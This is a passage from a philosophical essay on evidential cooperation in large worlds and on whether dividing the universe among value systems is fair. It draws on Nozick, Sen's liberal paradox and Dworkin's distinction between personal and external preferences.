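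Bargainers can usually say what they will do if talks fail, but distant agents never hold talks, so it isn't clear what baseline they would compare a compromise with. Treutlein leaves this question open. It matters because some baselines, including one set by what agents could threaten to do, can lead to a compromise that is worse for someone than no cooperation.

### A million to one

Forethought applies ECL to moral public goods. If someone spends a dollar on a private good, such as simulations of themselves, correlated agents elsewhere also spend a dollar on their own private goods. Most of these are worthless to that person. If the person instead spends the dollar on something that all the agents value, every correlated agent's matching dollar counts. The advantage of shared goods therefore depends on a ratio:

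(correlated agents who share one's consensus values) ÷ (correlated agents who share one's private values)

Suppose someone values private goods 1,000 times as much as shared ones, and for each correlated agent who shares their private values, a million share their consensus values. The table shows matching dollars for each agent who shares the private values, assuming that this agent always makes the same choice as the person deciding. Here, a correlation of 1% means that the person's choice makes another agent one percentage point more likely to choose the same.

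| How one spends a dollar | Matching dollars that count | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the private good | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On the shared good, perfect correlation | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| On the shared good, 1% correlation | about 10,000 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| On the shared good, 0.01% correlation | about 100 | 1 | about 100 |

With perfect correlation, the shared good is worth 1,000 times as much as the private one. At 1% correlation it is worth ten times as much, at about 0.1% the two are equal, and at 0.01% it is worth a tenth as much. Making the universe a billion times larger doesn't change this by itself, since it multiplies both parts of the ratio by a billion.

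Forethought suggests the real ratio could exceed 10³⁰. There are astronomically many possible human genomes and life histories, as well as other kinds of minds that may exist. Someone who cares only about their own consumption shares that value with nobody. But Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely private values are linked to ways of making decisions, and so about the size of the multiplier.

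### No free ride, even for a ruler

In the earlier model of ten billion people, each person did best if everyone else contributed to the shared good and they didn't. Under ECL, someone who refuses to contribute gets evidence that similar agents refuse too, so they can't expect the others to contribute for them. Pretending to help doesn't work either, since, as Oesterheld notes, someone who makes a half-hearted effort should expect the same from the others. The same would apply to deleting a value to avoid contributing, since correlated agents would presumably delete theirs too.

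Agents whose decisions aren't correlated with ours can benefit without contributing. This doesn't weaken our reason to contribute, because our refusal wouldn't make them any more likely to do so.

ECL could also work for a sole ruler of Earth. In the earlier model, a ruler bought no shared goods because nobody else was left to share the cost. With ECL, the partners are outside the ruler's domain, and their number doesn't depend on how people on Earth divide power. But cooperation would then depend on whether the ruler accepted an unusual argument in decision theory. If power were more widely spread, some people could act on ECL even if others rejected it.

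A group that acts on ECL gets no resources it can use in return. Any benefits occur in places it will never see, so it can never check that they happened. If its rivals keep reinvesting their resources, its share of influence here will shrink.

### If only causes count

Causal decision theorists reject step 5 of the argument because our choices have no effect on what distant agents do. Their view is common. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for causal and evidential decision theory, and about 20% gave the evidential answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to give the causal answer.

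Critics of evidential reasoning often use medical examples. Suppose a gene makes people want to chew gum and causes deadly throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum helps in both groups, yet gum-chewers die more often overall because so many of them have the gene. Giving up gum just to avoid evidence of having the gene would be foolish, and critics say it is just as foolish to cooperate just to avoid evidence that distant agents defect.

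Oesterheld replies that the correlation in the medical example arises because the gene causes both the chewing and the disease, whereas similar agents make the same choice because they work through the same reasoning, much as two calculators give the same answer. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with similar agents. This answers the medical example, but a causal decision theorist can still say that our choice has no effect on what the distant agent does.

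Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right might still cooperate. In the case above with perfect correlation, switching a dollar to the shared good gains 999,000 units if evidential decision theory is right and loses 999 if causal decision theory is right. Someone who wants the best expected result should switch if they think evidential decision theory is more than about 0.1% likely to be right. But this assumes that we can compare gains and losses across decision theories. It also allows a theory that someone considers almost certainly false to determine what they do if the gains under it are large enough.

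### Weak correlations and near-copies

Most distant agents are not copies of us, and most have probably never considered ECL. Oesterheld argues that there may be enough of them for even weak correlations with our decisions to matter. If our cooperation raises our estimate of each agent's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more out of a billion to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks agents that tend to do the opposite of what we do are rare, since learning that one agent cooperated would hardly make us expect less cooperation from the rest.

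A more serious possibility is that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves. Such agents would share nearly all our values, so there would be little to trade. Oesterheld points out that people can agree about decision theory and still have very different values, since a decision theory is about how to achieve whatever goals one has. This makes it plausible that some correlated agents want different things, but it doesn't make it plausible that they outnumber the near-copies by a million to one.

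Treutlein's model shows how much depends on this. In a simple version with two kinds of agent, let p be the fraction of relevant agents that we expect to have the other kind of values. Let G be what we gain when one of them compromises, and L what we lose when an agent with our own values does. If there are very many agents, cooperation benefits us when

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If G is 10 and L is 1, p has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. Forethought's case easily meets the condition if correlation is perfect. Nearly all agents have different private values, so the left side is about 1, while the right side is 999 divided by a million, or about 0.001.

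The gains can also shrink faster than p. If value grows with the square root of resources, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of p, so halving p leaves about a quarter of them. Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly with logarithmic values, which reach diminishing returns sooner.

The model also includes an equilibrium concept suited to ECL, in which each agent takes the best action given what that action indicates about the others. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can both cooperate in such an equilibrium. But Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than the ordinary, uncooperative equilibrium is also an equilibrium of this kind, so the concept doesn't settle which compromise the agents would choose. The model shows that cooperation between distant agents is coherent, but not whether our decisions are correlated with theirs.

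The cooperators don't have to include everyone. Treutlein finds that some agents may do better by forming a smaller group, and that two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A person who wants the universe left untouched could be made worse off in this way if most distant cooperators want to settle it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) includes several papers from 2023 on open problems, such as cooperation between agents in unequal positions and when evidential reasoners should look for evidence about correlations. According to the overview, ECL isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

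### Guessing what distant agents want

To help distant agents, we need some idea of their values, but nobody has observed an alien civilisation. Oesterheld suggests starting from evolution. Most intelligent beings probably evolved, and evolution tends to favour some concern for others who can reciprocate. Many may therefore care about justice, welfare or freedom, and very few about any particular human nation or religion. Shifting resources towards widely shared concerns would satisfy more of the cooperators.

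Oesterheld gives several reasons for caution. Some agents may have only private concerns and would lose from such a shift. Others may care about the universe at large only after meeting urgent needs of their own. Many, like most humans, may care much less about distant places than nearby ones, and nothing we do in our region can help an agent who doesn't care what happens here. Wilderness is a doubtful case. Some distant agents may want nature left untouched on other planets too, but Oesterheld remarks that alien habitats may often be slimy and full of frightening animals, which could limit their appeal.

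We don't know how common other agents' values are, but we don't know how common our own are either, so this uncertainty isn't a reason to serve only our own. We could also leave most of the guessing to better-informed successors and, for now, try to ensure that they take ECL seriously. Forethought hopes that cooperation with many kinds of minds would favour goods with broad appeal, which may be more likely to be truly valuable. But it acknowledges that civilisations capable of ECL might mainly share a liking for useful things such as survival, growth and knowledge.

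Shared values can also be terrible. Oesterheld imagines the letter game played by 20 sadists who, instead of dollars, receive hours to torture someone. If they reason alike, they should cooperate, and the result is more torture. Whether ECL reduces suffering therefore depends on what the cooperators want.

### When knowledge breaks the correlation

Suppose you are about to post your reply to Hofstadter's letter when a postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, tells you that 18 of the other 19 people will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. But the postal worker says something similar to everybody, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. The information leaves them all poorer, even though each of them would want to have it.

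Experiments suggest that knowledge affects people this way to some extent. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld describes, 97% of people defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated. When they didn't know, 63% defected. Oesterheld still doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind. When Hofstadter ran a real version of the letter game, 14 of the 20 participants defected, and those who cooperated mostly had other reasons.

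One remedy is to be *updateless*, which means doing what you would have committed to before getting the information. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would pay it $100 on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. People who had all made this kind of commitment would ignore the postal worker and cooperate.

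This doesn't help if most agents aren't updateless. Anyone who leaves ECL to wiser successors also faces a difficulty. The successors would need to learn much more about distant civilisations to know what those civilisations want, but they might also learn what those civilisations choose, and then their own choices would no longer provide evidence of it.

### What additive values gain

Suppose there are a trillion civilisations, each with one unit of suffering that it could easily end. One per cent of them make decisions that are perfectly correlated with ours, and the rest will do nothing. The table shows what happens if we decide to end our own suffering.

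| Value | If we do nothing | If we end our own suffering |
|---|---|---|
| As little total suffering as possible | 1,000 billion units | 990 billion units |
| As little suffering per civilisation as possible | 1 unit | 0.99 units |
| No suffering anywhere | fails | fails |

Someone with an additive value can count their choice, in the evidential sense, as ending 10 billion units of suffering instead of one. It doesn't matter to them that 99% of civilisations carry on as before. Treutlein's main results apply to additive values but not directly to averages, though in this example cooperation also lowers average suffering.

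Values that a single instance anywhere would satisfy are harder to coordinate on. A thousand distant civilisations might each want a theorem to be proved at least once and not care about a second proof. They would waste effort if they all proved it, and fail if each left the work to the others. Correlation between their choices makes this worse, as it did for the groups that formed blocs.

### No suffering in an infinite universe

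ECL does nothing for a strict all-or-nothing value in the example, because 990 billion civilisations still contain suffering. If the universe had infinitely many independent regions, each with the same nonzero chance of suffering, suffering would be practically certain to occur somewhere. "No suffering anywhere" may therefore already be false, and no choice of ours could make it true. By the same reasoning, if someone wants a certain kind of life or art to exist somewhere, it probably already does.

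A value that is certain to fail whatever we do gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Someone who holds such a value could still hope that we are alone in a finite universe, and should then act as if we are, because only in that case can their choices make a difference to the value. But then they would have nobody to cooperate with. ECL needs many distant civilisations, and the more there are, the more certain it is that at least one of them contains suffering and isn't correlated with us.

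People who hold such a value could restate it in several ways.

| Restated wish | Whether ECL can help | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| No suffering within our reach | No | Concern for anyone farther away |
| Nobody who reasons as we do causes suffering | Only with near-perfect correlation | Concern about suffering that others cause |
| As little total suffering as possible | Yes, if the total is finite | The special importance of the last case |
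| Suffering in the smallest possible fraction of regions | Yes | The importance of any finite number of regions |

People could at least achieve the first version, through the payments, treaties and inspections discussed earlier. But its scope shrinks as galaxies drift out of reach. Torture in a distant galaxy that counts this year might not count next year, and a group could satisfy the wish by sending its torturers far enough away.

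The second version is still a weakest-link value, so a single exception among the agents who reason much as we do would defeat it.

The third version turns the wish into an additive value. Its holder would accept some new suffering here to prevent more elsewhere, which the original wish was probably meant to rule out. In an infinite universe, the total may be infinite whatever the correlated agents do, so one can't show by simple addition that they improved anything. Oesterheld acknowledges that infinities severely complicate ECL, but expects a solution to preserve most of ECL's conclusions.

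The fourth version avoids infinite totals by taking the fraction of regions with suffering inside a large sphere and finding the limit of that fraction as the sphere grows. If 1% of all civilisations make the same choice as we do, our choice could be accompanied by a change of up to one percentage point in this limit. But no single civilisation can change the limit by itself. If people ended all suffering in the 20 billion galaxies within reach and no distant agents did the same, the limit would not change.

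## Whether dividing the universe fairly assumes values about one's own share

People will have to decide what to do with the 20 billion galaxies they can still affect. One popular proposal is to divide them among value systems in proportion to how many people hold each one, or how much power those people have. Each group could then do as it liked with its share. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers it possible that groups will end up with territories roughly in proportion to the power they have when settlement begins. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) thinks that the philosopher Robert Nozick's version of the idea is arguably the closest thing to a consensus in AI alignment, effective altruism and related movements about what a good future would look like.

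### The case for dividing

*Stratified Utopia* argues for dividing the universe by distance, much like the earlier bargain that gave the majority the Milky Way and utilitarians the rest. The nearest 1% would go to values that need few resources but need them near Earth, such as keeping sacred places intact. The other 99% would go to values that can use any amount of resources anywhere. Each side would get about 99% of what it wants. The essay calls this fair because neither side makes an unreasonable sacrifice or loses anything it would mourn.

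There is also a good case that division would keep the peace, since no group has to defeat the others or persuade them first. People who disagree about almost everything can still consent to it, because each group only has to accept that the others will be left alone too.

A third defence of dividing the universe is that it insures against moral error. Suppose there are five moral views, only one is right, and nobody knows which. If one view, chosen at random, controls everything, there is a 20% chance that the future goes as well as it could and an 80% chance that it is worth little. If each view gets a fifth of the universe, a fifth of it is certain to go well. The expected value is about the same, but division avoids the risk of losing everything. Groups might also learn from one another's experiments.

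The proposal leaves open what "in proportion" means. A group with 10% of the people and 60% of the wealth would get six times as much if shares were based on power rather than population. A group that can copy digital minds could easily inflate its population, and power may reflect past theft. Even if everyone agreed on the shares, there would be the harder question of whether a division that treats all groups alike also treats all values alike.

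### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known precursor of the proposal. As the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains, Nozick starts from the fact that people differ, so no two would choose exactly the same world to live in. He then imagines that people can create worlds just by thinking of them, and that the inhabitants of each world can stay or create another. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world they would rather live in. Such a world is a utopia for its inhabitants, and different people will need different ones.

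In real life, communities that people can form, join and leave take the place of the imagined worlds, and a minimal state stops communities from invading one another. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, discusses two ways in which communities differ from the worlds in the model: moving between communities can be expensive, so people may stay somewhere they dislike, and communities can interfere with one another. Distant galaxies would be closer than communities to Nozick's isolated worlds in that they would interfere with one another less, but much further from them in that many people could never leave.

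Bader also describes the framework as the most extensive state that is always compatible with everyone living in the kind of community they think best. This covers people's preferences about their own community, which Bader calls self-regarding, but not their preferences about anyone else's. Bader leaves those out because utopia has to be best for everybody, so it can only consist in satisfying preferences that are jointly satisfiable. If one group wants everyone to follow its religion and another group refuses, no arrangement can satisfy both.

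Nozick sorts utopians by their attitude to other communities. Existentialists don't mind how others live, missionaries want to convert them by persuasion, and imperialists are willing to use force. Somebody who would use force to end torture in a neighbouring community is an imperialist by this classification. Under Nozick's framework, imperialists can still run their own community as they please. There is no other community they would rather live in, but they want the rest of the world to be different.

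### Equal shares, unequal results

One objection to division is that it satisfies people with own-share values but asks people with global-state values to put up with whatever happens in most of the universe. *Stratified Utopia* says that nobody would have anything to mourn, but this is true only if people near Earth don't mind what happens in distant galaxies, and someone who hates suffering may mind a great deal.

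Dividing the universe doesn't work as insurance for an all-or-nothing value either, because a gamble on the whole universe serves such a value better than a guaranteed share. If one of the five groups would cause suffering, division gives that group a share to do it in, so the loss that division was meant to insure against becomes certain.

But every rule suits some values better than others, so it isn't enough to show that division does. A universal ban on torture, for example, would suit torturers badly. Bader concedes that any framework, including the minimal state, imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

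A more serious form of the charge concerns why preferences about other people's regions are excluded. If the reason is that people can't satisfy them all together, it doesn't pick out the right preferences when groups are dividing resources. Two groups that each want to own every star have values purely about their own shares, yet these clash completely. A group that wants no suffering anywhere hardly clashes with one that wants to fill its own galaxies with monuments, because the builders can avoid causing suffering while giving up very little. Bader's argument is about which community people live in, where own-share preferences clash less often. Even there, as Bader notes, a community may be unable to survive without a member who would rather leave.

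### Sen's paradox with two regions

The economist Amartya Sen showed that letting people decide their own affairs can conflict with giving them what they all prefer. Under the *Pareto principle*, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have the final say over some choice that is their own business. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that no method of choosing can respect both principles for every possible set of preferences.

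In Sen's example, as Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) recounts it, Prude wants nobody to read a pornographic book but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. If each decides for himself whether to read it, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer the reverse.

The same thing can happen when two groups divide the universe. Suppose A and B each own one region, and some people in both regions would volunteer to fight to the death for an audience. A hates these fights but would rather hold them itself, rarely and with doctors present, than have B hold them every day. B loves the fights and would especially love to see A's people take them up.

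| Outcome | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No fights | 1st | 4th |
| Fights only in A's region | 2nd | 2nd |
| Fights only in B's region | 3rd | 3rd |
| Fights in both regions | 4th | 1st |

A prefers to have no fights in its own region whatever B does, and B prefers to have fights in its own region whatever A does. If each decides for its own region, there will be fights only in B's. But both groups would prefer to have them only in A's.

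The conflict disappears if each group cares only about its own region. A then has a region without fights, B has one with fights, and each gets everything it wants. Dividing the universe is therefore certain to give these groups the best available outcome only if neither has preferences about the other's region.

A and B could agree that A will hold fights and B will give them up. But A would then be better off cancelling its fights, and B would be better off restarting its own, so somebody would have to enforce the deal. Nozick replied to Sen that rights remove some options and leave people to choose among the rest, rather than being part of a ranking of outcomes.

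However, Sen's paradox is not a very good argument against division. Both groups prefer that the group that hates fights holds them and the group that loves them goes without. Each prefers this only because of what it wants for the other. Many people will conclude that the two groups should mind their own business, which is roughly what defenders of division recommend.

### Personal and external preferences

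In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for disregarding such preferences. He distinguished *personal preferences*, which are about what one gets or does oneself, from *external preferences*, which are about what other people get or do. He thought that a government that counts external preferences fails to treat people as equals, because what someone gets depends partly on whether others respect their way of life.

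Suppose a town of 100 people can build a theatre or a swimming pool. Forty want to go to the theatre and 30 want to swim. The other 30 would use neither but think plays are immoral. If the town counts only personal preferences, the theatre wins 40 to 30. If it also counts external preferences, the pool wins 60 to 40, and the theatregoers lose because of their neighbours' disapproval. In effect, the swimmers' wishes are counted twice, once for themselves and once through the 30 people who favour their side.

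This is a good argument against letting disapproval decide. But a rule that excludes every external preference also excludes the wish that strangers have enough to eat, or that nobody live in slavery. All the moral public goods discussed earlier depend on external preferences. Under such a rule, the nobles who would each vote for a tax to help the peasants would have to pretend they cared only about their own incomes.

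### One bargain counted twice

The loss from ignoring external preferences is clearest when they are easy to satisfy. Suppose A and B each own half of the universe. B gets 1 per unit from some practice in its half, and could get 0.9 per unit from a harmless substitute. A gets 1 per unit from its own half, but loses 1 for every unit of the universe in which the practice occurs. An arbitrator who wants the highest total has to decide whether to ban the practice.

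| Decision | B | A, counting only its own half | A, counting everything it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice continues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ban without compensation | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ban, and A gives B a tenth of the universe | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the arbitrator counts only what each group wants in its own half, the total is 1.00 when the practice continues and 0.95 when a ban ends it, so the practice continues. The arbitrator sees no reason for A to complain, since nothing has happened to A's half.

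If the arbitrator counts everything that both groups want, the total is 0.50 with the practice and 0.95 with a ban. If A also compensates B for the ban with a tenth of the universe, and B uses the substitute there too, B has 0.54 instead of 0.50, and A has 0.40 instead of 0. Any transfer between about 5.6% and 50% of the universe would leave both better off than they are with the practice. By the first method of counting, A would seem to be giving up a fifth of its wealth for nothing.

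Defenders of division can reply that the groups don't need an arbitrator, because division lets them trade. B starts with the right to continue the practice, but A can offer B something in return for stopping. This answer works for two groups that trust each other, but moral trade becomes much harder when there are many owners or when some of them make threats.

Division still determines which group has to compensate the other, as the law did for Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser. If A began with a right to forbid the practice, B wouldn't trade for permission, and the groups would end with 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. Under division, A has to give up a tenth of the universe to get B to stop.

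Counting everything people want doesn't always lead to a ban. If A lost only 0.05 per unit, it would lose 0.025 in total from the practice, while B would lose 0.05 from a ban, so the arbitrator would let the practice continue.

### A truce that never claimed to be neutral

Some defenders of division may say it was only meant as a truce. After centuries of religious war, people might sensibly agree to leave one another alone without first proving that this is fair to every religion.

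This is a reasonable defence of division, but it means giving up some of its moral appeal. A truce reflects what the parties could do to one another, so those who dislike its terms have less reason to keep to them once they become stronger. Simple division is also only one candidate for a settlement that everyone can accept. In the bargain above, both groups would rather have a division with a ban and a payment.

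### Meddling, bigotry and majorities

A second reply is that counting external preferences rewards people for having them. If the arbitrator banned the practice without requiring A to give up anything in return, A could win future disputes by exaggerating its distress, or by raising its children to be more easily upset. Groups that left others alone would lose influence to groups with what Christiano calls meddling preferences.

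Requiring compensation removes most of this incentive, because a group that only pretends to be horrified won't give up a tenth of the universe. But sincere preferences can still be terrible. Suppose the practice is B's religion, and A loses 1 per unit because it can't bear the thought of people praying to the wrong god. Every figure in the table stays the same. If B is happy to change its religion for a tenth of the universe, perhaps nobody should stop it. But the arbitrator would ban the religion even without compensation, because the total rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Hardly anyone thinks that sincere disgust gives people a right to such a ban.

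Majorities with external preferences could also ban what minorities prize. Suppose ten groups each own a tenth of the universe. One has a practice that is worth 0.05 more to it than any alternative, and each of the other nine loses 0.005 from knowing that the practice goes on. The nine would vote to ban it, although their combined loss is only 0.045. If they had to compensate the minority in full, they wouldn't seek a ban, because they would have to give up 0.05 to gain 0.045.

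A duty to compensate therefore protects harmless minorities quite well, but it also protects torturers, who could demand payment for stopping. To decide when an owner deserves compensation, we need to know which practices the owner had a right to, and we can't learn that by adding up the wishes of A and B.

### Victims and onlookers

If B's practice is torture, the table leaves out the losses of the people B tortures. Suppose they lose 5 for each unit of the universe in which the torture occurs, or 2.5 in total. This is far more than either group has at stake, and it would justify a ban even if A had never heard of B.

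The victims' wish not to be in pain is also a personal preference, since it is about their own lives. Someone who accepts everything Dworkin says about external preferences can therefore still want to ban torture in every region, because of the victims' pain rather than A's horror. If only personal preferences counted, the onlookers would lose their say.

One way to tell the two kinds of ban apart is to ask who could waive them. If a ban exists only to satisfy A, then A can sell B an exemption, and nobody else has grounds to object. But A has no right to sell an exemption from a ban that exists to protect the victims, however much B offers, and most people would regard a group that took money to permit torture as an accomplice.

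This suggests that suffering and wilderness are different. If settlers land on a lifeless moon, nobody there has a claim against them. People elsewhere who wanted it to stay untouched may be deeply disappointed and may deserve a hearing, but the settlers haven't injured them. Conservationists can answer that the moon is valuable in itself and that their view is a belief about what is good, not just a taste. They may be right, but many people think that a belief about what is good doesn't justify using force against someone unless somebody has a claim to protection. On that view, conservationists may keep reserves in their own share and buy more, but they may not impose them on other people.

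The same reasoning applies to people who value variety. A universe of identical happy lives might be a great loss, but it contains no victims. A wilderness full of animals is more complicated because some of them may suffer terribly, and their claims could count against preserving it as it is.

Victims' claims don't support everything that opponents of suffering want. The volunteers who fight to the death have agreed to suffer, and so have people who climb mountains or fast for religious reasons. Someone who wants no suffering anywhere would like all of this to stop, but the claims of people who freely accept their suffering can't justify a ban.

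Other victims can't make claims at all. Forethought points out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated people protested and organised, which chickens can't do. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain, and even enjoy servitude that may be bad for them. It is hard to say whether such minds are victims. Nothing is wrong by their own preferences, so to call them victims we would have to judge their lives by our own standards, as A did with B's religion.

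### Division with a short list of prohibitions

One compromise is to divide the universe but apply a few rules everywhere. Owners could do as they liked in their own regions, but they could not engage in practices such as torture, slavery or creating minds to make them suffer. Everyone might also have a right to leave any region.

Nozick came to hold a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, his later work divides ethics into several layers. The first, which he calls the ethics of respect, consists of negative rights, which are rights that others not do certain things to us. He thought this was the only layer that any society could make compulsory.

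A framework for utopia can't supply the list of prohibitions by itself. Bader shows that it doesn't even rule out killing. A community is stable if all its members want to stay, and its rulers can achieve this by killing or brainwashing everyone who would rather leave. The framework also doesn't settle who owns what. The prohibitions have to come from a moral view, so anyone who adds them gives up the claim to be neutral about morality.

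A right to leave would prevent some abuse, since people rarely choose to stay where others torture them. But Ramsahoye describes a future of closed communities, some utopias and others dystopias, with defences so strong that nobody can leave and no outside ideas can get in. Governments there might create citizens who never want to leave. The differences between communities would then last indefinitely, and good ones would have no way to influence bad ones.

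A short list of rules, if somebody can enforce it, would give people who weigh suffering heavily but not absolutely most of what they want. Most owners would give up very little. People who want an untouched universe would get nothing from the list, and they shouldn't if a rule belongs on it only when it protects someone with a claim.

Applying that test requires agreement about who can be a victim. One group might describe a computation as a weather forecast, while another believes it contains minds in agony. The first group would see a ban as outsiders' superstition. Letting each group use its own description doesn't solve the problem. Mapping Ignorance reports that in 2019 the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's paradox to people who understand the same events differently, and found that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle.

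Uncertainty about victims may still favour a ban when switching to a substitute loses little. In the example with B, a ban loses 0.05 in value, and the practice harms its victims by 2.5 if they can feel pain. The ban is worthwhile on average if the chance that they can is above 2%. But if this reasoning applied to every entity that might conceivably suffer, the list of bans would soon become long.

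The contents of the list would also depend on who wrote it. If every owner had to agree, a single torturer could keep torture off the list. If a large majority were enough, it could add religions it disliked. If the most powerful group decided, the list would be only as good as that group's values. Ramsahoye cites the British East India Company's ban on burning widows as an example of outside influence ending a moral catastrophe. Many people would agree that the ban was right without thinking that an armed trading company should write laws for the universe.

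The writers might also leave something out. Few people in 1700 would have thought of including slavery, and the first settlers may likewise fail to notice a wrong of their own. Forethought suggests that treaties on space resources and the rights of digital minds could be written to expire unless governments renew them. People could then regularly add victims they had overlooked, though they could also drop ones already protected.

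Ramsahoye proposes a kind of online parliament in which AI representatives speak for different cultures. This would spread the power to write rules more widely than conquest would. But the seats would belong to cultures, so digital minds built never to complain, and chickens, would have a voice only if some culture chose to speak for them.
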